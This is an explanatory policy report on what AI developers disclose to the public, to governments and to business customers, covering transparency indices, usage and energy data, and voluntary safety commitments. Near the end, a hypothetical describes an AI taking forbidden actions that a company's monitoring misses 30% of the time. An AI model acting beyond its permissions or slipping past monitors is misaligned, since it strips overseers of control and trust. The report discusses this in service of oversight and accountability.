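# Public and partial disclosure of AI's impacts: what governments and business customers are told that the public is not

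## Who can be told about AI's effects, and what is there to tell?

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclose AI impacts when they tell others what they know about their models' effects. AI impacts are the effects of AI in use on people, work, health, the economy and the environment, including accidents and misuse. Downstream providers build their own products on a model that another company trained. For example, a bank's chat assistant may run on a system whose workings the bank has never seen. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and especially frontier models, the most capable of their time.

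Developers learn things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, because conversations pass through their servers and their staff receive complaints. Developers publish some of this information, give some only to governments, and share some only with the businesses that pay for their models. The people a model affects are often neither officials nor business customers, and some never use it, such as job applicants whose letters are sorted by an employer's software or households next to a data centre.

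### What a developer knows

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly score of how much developers tell the public, lists 100 things a company could disclose. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and consequences. The items range from the amount of water used in a training run to the five largest government contracts for the model's use. Most of what matters for understanding AI's effects falls under six headings.

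| Kind of information | Example | Mainly describes | When a developer can first have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | How many people use the model, where and for what | Impact | After release |
| Harm and accidents | Cases of misuse, security failures, injuries | Impact | After release |
| Work and the economy | Which tasks customers hand over to the model | Impact | After release |
| Energy and water | Consumption in training and in daily use | Input and impact | From training onwards |
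| Test results | Whether the model can help someone write malware | Risk | Once the model exists |
| Training data | Sources, licences, personal data | Input | Before or during training |

An impact is an effect that has happened, a risk is one that might happen, and an input is something the developer used to build the model, such as computing power. Lawmakers treat the three differently, partly because of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that a developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but can test the model only after building it and measure its effects only after releasing it. Companies like to know in advance whether a rule covers them, and legislators have so far mostly used computing power as the trigger. A disclosure due before release can only cover inputs and risks, so a government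 that wants to learn about impacts has to keep asking after release.

The rows on energy and water and on usage need some care. Energy and water are inputs when a company trains a model, but the drain on a local grid is an impact, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Some companies publish the footprint of an average exchange with a chatbot, which Wan and colleagues consider incomplete. The calculation supports this view, since the total is the footprint of training plus the footprint per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges, and most companies do not publish that number. Usage figures show exposure more than effect. For example, a count of conversations about tax returns does not establish that any accountant lost work.

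Developers do not always have the information themselves. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that the firms running their models do not report back how much they use them or for what. A developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud company for energy figures. When a developer discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding the information or does not have it.

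### Three routes, and the documents that travel along them

AI developers can disclose information in three ways. Public disclosure means publishing it. Government-only disclosure means giving it to a regulator or other public body that keeps it confidential. Downstream-only disclosure means giving it only to firms that build on or buy the model, often under contract. The last two are forms of partial disclosure. A single law can use all three. Under the EU's AI Act, developers publish a summary of their training data and give further information, for example on risk mitigation, to authorities and downstream firms.

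Developers disclose much of this in a few standard documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. A system card, or model card, gives the results of the developer's pre-release tests, with basic details of the model's training and possible limits. A safety framework sets out how the developer will assess and limit severe risks. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds tighter security, restrictions on use and live monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

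An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Authorities often keep these reports confidential because people report their own mistakes more readily that way. NASA runs a confidential scheme of this sort for American aviation. For AI, this means the public can usually read system cards and safety frameworks, which deal mostly with what might go wrong, but often can't read the reports of what did. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public AI Incidents Monitor, but it draws mostly on press coverage, so it contains largely what journalists had already found.

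### One finding and the people who could use it

Suppose a developer's chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Its safety staff run an automated classifier over a week of conversations, and it flags 0.2% of users, or 200,000 people, as seeking help in a mental-health crisis.

If the company tells only a regulator, officials can ask how the chatbot responds to these people, require safeguards, ask rival companies the same question, and warn health services to expect more referrals. Without the figure, they must wait for complaints and newspaper stories. But if the regulator keeps the figure private, nobody outside can judge whether officials acted on it.

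Suppose a hospital has bought the model to answer patients' questions about appointments. If the developer tells its business customers what it has found, the hospital can send certain messages straight to a nurse, have its own clinicians test the system, or decide not to use it for psychiatric patients. If the developer says nothing, the hospital finds out from its own patients, one at a time. A confidentiality clause could also stop the hospital from warning a nearby clinic that uses the same model.

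Journalists need the figure to be published before they can ask what the company does for 200,000 people a week and whether its competitors have looked. They can still learn of individual tragedies from families and court files, but without the figure they have no denominator, so they can't tell readers whether these are freak events or part of a pattern.

A researcher needs both the number and the method behind it. Because crises are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand users who are *not* in crisis, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, half of the developer's total. The count also doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone, since people may turn to it because they are already in distress. A researcher with the error rates and some access to data could study whether the conversations help. Otherwise, they would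 have to recruit volunteers and ask them, which will miss many of the people in the worst state.

Users probably gain the least from the head count alone. It might lead someone to call a crisis line instead of using the chatbot, or a parent to ask what a teenager talks to it about at night. But users would most like to know whether the chatbot's answers are any good, which the head count doesn't show. Still, they need to hear of the finding before they can ask about the answers.

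In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because ChatGPT's total of 800 million weekly users was also public, the Australian Psychological Society could convert those shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

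OpenAI cautioned that its method accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful fraction of the true cases, and that later figures might not be comparable. It reported that an updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65–80% less often, which is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the standard and made the estimate. Outside clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and also found improvement, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI rightly withholds the underlying conversations to protect privacy, so readers of the post cannot recompute the percentages. Courts may yet examine the matter more closely, since a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT now form a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

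### Open models, and figures that nobody reads

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes between openness and transparency, which people often confuse. A model is open if its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are publicly available. A company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and study it closely, which helps safety research. But the weights don't show how many people use the model or how it affects their jobs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have released weights while disclosing rather little about their practices, whereas the AI company Writer discloses a lot but doesn't release its weights.

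Releasing a model openly can even make its impacts harder to measure. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer never receives their conversations, so the invented company above would have nothing to classify. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the sites hosting such models could instead publish periodic counts of downloads, queries or users.

Publishing information also doesn't ensure that people understand it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, give the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and fail to curb predatory lending. They expect complete disclosures about training data to overwhelm ordinary consumers in the same way, so they want rules that serve intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a technical document into something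 people can act on. This seems right, and it changes how to read the crisis example, because much of the benefit of publication reaches users through journalists and researchers. A disclosure can therefore do users some good even when few of them read it, as long as someone competent does.

Current transparency practices appear to suit people who build AI or work on AI policy better than people who use it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy people. The groups are small, and the researchers found most of the policy respondents through personal contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between users and builders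 is wide enough to take seriously.

### Transparency as a means

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, makes the fullest general case for transparency. It calls transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal" goal whose purpose is accountability. Outsiders should be able to learn what a company knew and did, check it, and make the company answer for it. Disclosure often achieves only the first of these, so the report pairs it with independent testing and whistleblower protection.

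They argue largely from history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, yet paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. The first American rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, and the big settlement with the states came only in 1998. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. In both industries, the firms with the best evidence also had the most to lose from sharing it.

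The tobacco case is a strong reason to make AI developers share what they already know. It is not evidence that they are hiding a secret of that size, and OpenAI did publish its own crisis figures. The tobacco case also suggests that publication alone may not be enough. Independent scientists had published robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the industry managed to cast doubt on it for years. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that someone independent has to verify what companies claim.

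They accept that a government agency or a credible outside auditor is sometimes the right recipient of the information. But they hold that policy should often put the public first, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm, and governments have limited staff to look for it. This argument is strongest for impacts, which turn up in ordinary life, and weaker for, for example, the details of a test on weapons-related abilities, where few members of the public could add anything.

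The report is an incomplete guide to AI's effects because its scope excludes jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, also leads the Transparency Index and co-wrote Shen and colleagues' paper, so agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

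## How much does the public know about AI's effects?

The public can find out a fair amount about what people use AI for, but not much about the energy and water it consumes. Almost nobody knows how often it harms people. The most systematic evidence on what the public can find out comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from several American universities has published three times since October 2023.

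### How the Index works

Wan and colleagues score each of the Index's 100 indicators yes or no. A company gets a point for an indicator if it has disclosed enough about its flagship model. One indicator covers how much energy the final training run used, and another covers statistics on how often the company enforces its usage rules.

For the 2025 edition, seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settling the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, and these exchanges raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

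A company can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. This rule is reasonable because it rewards honesty, but it means that a high score doesn't always show that a company has published figures. Writer gets full marks for usage data, yet no company in the Index publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

The Index's seven "impact" indicators cover which products run on the model, how many people use those products, which businesses and governments buy the model, and whether the company has assessed the model's benefits. None of them covers harm, though other parts of the Index cover misuse and security incidents.

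### What the scores show

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The table gives each company's total, with its points for usage data and impact in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Usage data, 2025 (out of 5) | Impact, 2025 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | 5 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 2 |
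| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The 13 companies averaged 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, earned most of those points. The other ten, including the makers of well-known models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, told the public much less, averaging 12% on usage data and 13% on impact.

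### Has transparency really fallen?

Stanford HAI announced the Index's 2025 results under the headline that transparency in AI is on the decline. Several companies have probably become less transparent, but the 17-point drop in the average score is a poor measure of that change because almost everything about the Index changed between the two editions.

First, the questions changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as the first edition. The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and only 9 left unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

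The list of companies also changed. The four that entered in 2025 average 21.5 points, which lowers the mean. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to about 49. So roughly two-thirds of the headline drop comes from the change in companies, and the remaining six points include the effect of harder questions. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43, which is still above their first score.

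Scores also depend on how the information is collected. All the companies in the 2024 edition submitted their own reports, which often contained facts they had never published before, so some of that year's rise came from the method. In 2025, the reports that researchers had to compile themselves scored around half as high as the ones companies wrote. Part of this gap is probably real secrecy, because the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six items that an outsider can easily check, such as whether the terms of use are public. They averaged 4.6 points on these items, and the others averaged 3.5.

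Participation is a clearer sign of decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers its staff were too busy.

The best evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025, it gave no figure and wrote instead that its cloud suppliers have sustainability programmes. OpenAI used to name Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and no longer does. It also explained in GPT-4's system card how reviewers and automated classifiers catch misuse and when it suspends users, but the system card for its later model o3 has much less on enforcement. Meta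 published a list of forbidden behaviours for Llama 2 but nothing similar for Llama 4, for which it released no technical report.

Wan and colleagues count one change at Meta as a regression, but I would be inclined to call it an improvement if energy use were the only concern.

Meta used to disclose that it trained on 16,000 chips of a certain type. It now gives the type and the total running time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so a reader can estimate that the run took roughly 5 million kilowatt-hours, an estimate the old figure didn't allow. Wan and colleagues give examples of regressions in disclosure but don't count them all, so it's hard to tell how common they are.

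The scores are now a year old. Smith and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite no later edition, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, a Brazilian news report from October 2026, still uses the 2025 results. Companies have since replaced the models that the Index scored, so for more recent information we have to look at each effect separately.

### Usage and work

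Developers publish more about usage than about any other effect. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this because it has released findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with its model, Claude. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that businesses connecting to Claude through their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of cases, versus about half for people using the Claude app. OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that around 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work.

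Morningstar's *Even OpenAI’s top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* describes an OpenAI study of more than 900 occupations, covering 99.7% of American employment. The study sorts jobs into those that will come under pressure first, those that could be reorganised and those that could see more demand, based on what AI can do, where humans remain essential and how much more customers would buy if prices fell.

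Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 developers and more than 150 documents, concludes that the public has more information than ever before about how AI is used and how it might affect jobs. It also finds that companies hosting their own models can study how people use them without compromising privacy, which weakens privacy as a reason for publishing nothing.

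Usage figures don't show how AI has affected anyone's job, because Anthropic can't see what a business does with its staff after handing a task to Claude. The study of occupations is a forecast, so it doesn't measure the effect either. To measure it, researchers would need to link usage data to employment records, which employers hold.

The public also knows more about some companies' AI than others'. Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek earned no points for usage data in the 2025 Index. A translator whose agency has just switched to Gemini, for example, can read about what Claude's users delegate, but she has to guess whether Gemini's users do the same, and she can't find out how much work agencies like hers have moved to it. This makes it harder for her to decide whether to retrain, and for her union to know what to bargain over. The people who label data and moderate content for AI companies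 know even less about their position as a group. Partnership on AI found no published company research on labour sourcing or the abuse of workers.

### Did OpenAI hold back bad news about jobs?

Because publishing this research is voluntary, a company can release the flattering parts and keep the rest. In December 2025, the magazine WIRED cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

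One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left that September after warning colleagues about a shift towards advocacy, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a broader complaint when he left in October 2024, that it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Some of WIRED's sources thought the company preferred positive results, such as a report that its AI saves users 40–60 minutes a day.

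OpenAI rejects this account. It told WIRED that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team, and it says its economists still publish rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

The evidence for suppression seems meaningful but limited. Several insiders told a similar story, and one gave up his job, but most are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect research that a company didn't publish. Kwon's memo doesn't settle much, since a company can work on solutions and still publish the problems. The 2026 study of occupations counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because it identifies jobs that could come under pressure. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) also launched an Economic Research Exchange, through which selected outside researchers study AI's economic effects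 in structured projects. Whether they can publish results that OpenAI would rather not see will be the main test of the programme.

### Mental health and other harms

OpenAI has published striking estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. These estimates do not count toward its score in the Index, because no indicator covers the subject. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that OpenAI discloses significantly more about the subject than Anthropic does. OpenAI's low score therefore understates what it has told the public about this effect.

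But one company's figures can't stand in for another's. People who use a companion app may be lonelier than people who ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, so the app's crisis rate could be much higher. A health service would need a figure for its own country that covers all the popular chatbots, while parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager would need a separate figure for each one.

Most other harms have no estimate. Partnership on AI found that developers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. Companies share some security incidents voluntarily but often overlook broader harm to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on other safety concerns.

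Public incident trackers only partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. A difference this large must come largely from what each tracker counts. The rise in both could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more news coverage. Without knowing how many people used the systems and how many incidents went unreported, nobody can turn these counts into a rate.

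Testing before release doesn't show what effects AI has in use either. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 post-release evaluations, and found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and declining.

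Outside researchers can make up for some of this. To test a model for bias, they mostly need access to it, so they can send it thousands of job applications with different names and compare the answers. This doesn't tell them how many employers use the model to sort real applications, or how many people it has turned down. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the predecessor of the 2026 Partnership on AI review, found that academics, civil society and policymakers all have limited information about use, impacts and incidents. Voters have even less information, and they have to choose between candidates who want to restrict AI and candidates who want to speed it up without knowing whether serious harm is rare or common.

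### Energy and water

Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. But the Index's environmental indicators cover only model training. Google is one of the ten, yet it publishes the energy use and emissions of an average prompt to its Gemini apps, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) points out.

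Meta does the opposite and publishes its training emissions, in two versions. The location-based figure reflects the electricity grid where the computers run, and the market-based figure takes account of the renewable electricity the company has bought. For Llama 3.3, the location-based figure is 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the market-based figure is effectively zero. Both follow accepted accounting rules, but someone who saw only the market-based figure would think that training the model had caused no emissions.

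Google gives figures for using a model but not for training it, while Meta gives figures for training one. Readers therefore can't calculate a total for either company or compare the two. Partnership on AI reaches much the same conclusion and calls for reporting standards. Business customers can see somewhat more. Amazon's cloud division, for example, launched a console in April 2026 that breaks down emissions by service and region, but it doesn't show emissions per unit of AI text. Microsoft's equivalent has no separate figure for AI services.

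The European Union collects better information than any of these companies publishes, but the Commission and national governments keep the most useful part, the figures for individual data centres, confidential. The public can see only totals for each country and for the whole EU. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation supplementing it, data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy use, water use, renewable electricity and reused heat to a European database every year. The directive also requires operators to publish information themselves, except for trade secrets.

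The scheme covers whole data centres, and one data centre may run a chatbot, a bank's accounts and a film-streaming service at the same time, so even the confidential figures wouldn't reveal the footprint of a particular model. They would still help people who live nearby. Wan and colleagues note that the rush to build data centres has contributed to higher energy prices. Water use is also largely a local matter. If a town council is about to vote on doubling the size of a data centre, residents can look up how much water all their country's data centres use together, but they can't find out how much that one already uses unless the operator tells them.

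## What have companies promised to publish, and what only to share with governments?

OpenAI chose to publish its crisis estimates, and Google chose to publish its energy figures. Since 2023, developers have also signed agreements about what they will disclose and to whom. None is legally binding, but laws in the EU and California now build on documents that companies first wrote to fulfill one of them.

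Seven companies signed the first agreement in July 2023, and the White House published the text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The same year, the G7 issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code open to any developer. Sixteen companies accepted further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

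Two more agreements followed in autumn 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI), according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 9 November, nine governments, including the Netherlands, and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026).

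| Agreement | What the public should get | What governments should get | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A report on each significant new model | Information on risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Companies publish dangerous-capability tests only where "responsible" |
| G7 code, 2023 | Transparency reports on significant new releases | Test reports and risk information, "as appropriate" | Reporting must protect intellectual property |
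| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework, and an account of how the company follows it | "More detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" | Companies may withhold what would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | "Non-sensitive findings" of evaluations | Information on serious incidents and warning signs | The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing incidents |

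### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House introduced its list of commitments by declaring that companies have a duty to test their systems and make the results public, but the commitments the companies signed were narrower. Each company can leave out tests of dangerous capabilities if it judges that publishing them would be irresponsible. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company didn't have to report on a slightly weaker model even if 50 million people used it.

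The promised reports are mostly about models and much less about their effects. They cover test results, weaknesses and risks such as bias. The signatories didn't promise to publish how many people use a model, how often it hurts someone or how much electricity it takes to run. So the gaps in public knowledge about accidents and energy are mostly not broken promises.

The G7 code comes closest to a commitment to tell the public about incidents. Under the code, developers should work towards reporting incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academics, and should share relevant information with the public. But it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so a company could follow it in good faith and still report very little.

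The G7 code has a public reporting scheme, which the OECD runs. Organisations answer questions about how they manage AI risks. They must leave out anything confidential, and the OECD publishes every answer in full, so officials learn nothing through this scheme that the public doesn't. The OECD doesn't check the answers. By 19 November 2026, organisations had filed 60 reports, including two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school.

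The OECD (2026) simplified the questions in May, partly to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The French developer Mistral was one of them, but six months later neither it nor any Chinese developer had a report on the list.

The Seoul commitments are the clearest example of a two-tier system of disclosure. Companies commit to publishing by default, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate.

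This arrangement makes sense for, say, a test showing which steps of making a pathogen a model can explain. It works less well for commercial information, because the company that owns the secret also decides how much society would gain from learning it.

The signatories defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. This is the United States for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and France for Mistral. None of the original 16 signatories had its headquarters in Britain or Germany, so those governments could receive the details only if a company chose to count them among its trusted actors.

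### Did companies keep their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and counted only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

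The results for disclosure differ greatly depending on who was supposed to receive the information.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that actually shares information on risks | 7 |
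| Share information with government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology and its effects | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information, so they didn't give credit for sharing information with the government based on membership alone. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that credit, because they had agreements that let the Institute test their models directly.

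The other 14 may have kept their promise, since a company that briefed officials only in private would leave no public trace and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some companies may not be free to reveal what they told a government.

The main weakness of a promise to share information in confidence is that the public can't check whether a company has kept it unless the company or the government at least confirms that something was shared. They could do this without revealing the contents. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after signing.

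The two scorers at first agreed on only 75.6% of the scores, largely because the commitments are vague. The paper gives two averages for how well companies protect their model weights, 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% is possible, since 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored above two-thirds. Nobody knows what the companies would have published without the agreement. Like the California report, the study shares researchers with the Transparency Index.

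The Seoul signatories' main promise was easier to check because each had to publish a safety framework. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%.

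This scoring is harsh for a young field, and it measures what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so a large part of the gap isn't due to AI being new.

The vague wording matters most for disclosure. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. If a company writes that it may pause training if a risk becomes severe, and a journalist later learns that it found a serious risk and continued training, she can't tell whether the company broke its word, even after reading the whole framework.

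Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a published list of changes, readers have to compare versions line by line to find them. The researchers seem right to conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

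The frameworks cover only severe risks, so they don't show what a model has done to jobs or to teenagers. Even so, lawmakers have started to rely on them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish theirs.

### The agreements of 2026

Under the White House Accord, companies set up four layers of control. They monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee receive all their reports and make sure problems get fixed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

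None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or send it to a government. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed for three months and told the board, but not regulators, customers or the public, the company would still comply fully with the Accord. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so even published audits might not be comparable.

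Independent directors who hear bad news directly could still prevent a good deal of harm. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies no points for internal audit, so the Accord would be real progress if companies followed it, though not in disclosure.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The American government could also get information through a voluntary review of some frontier models before release, which an executive order had created in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

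The Paris Declaration promises the public more information about testing. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. If they do, a hospital choosing between two models could compare the results instead of reading two system cards that report different tests. Developers also committed to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, though the declaration doesn't specify to whom.

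The public is offered less on incidents. The signatories recognised the value of companies and governments sharing timely information, with each other and among themselves, about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. They didn't include the public, which the G7 code had listed as a recipient three years earlier. This is a small piece of evidence that promised disclosure has shifted towards governments, though the code was worded so loosely that the public may not have lost much in practice.

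Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The 2023 results partly support him. Companies fairly reliably published what suited them, but there is much less evidence of disclosure beyond that.

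### Can outside evaluators publish without the company's approval?

Because companies needn't publish the audits, what the public learns from them depends largely on whether the auditors can publish. In September 2026, Amodei said that external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

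In October, Reuters gave a different account of the negotiations. Two unnamed people said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

The companies' worry is understandable, since the talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and see information that would be very valuable to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they work, and another was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

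Anthropic replied that the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while it builds a relationship with them. It had already chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

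OpenAI replied that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses 30% of the forbidden actions its AI takes, because it doesn't record what happens in one internal tool. A company that can only redact might remove the tool's name, which readers don't need, or the 30% figure, which they do. Either way, the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. A company with a right of approval could block the whole report, and nobody outside would know it existed.

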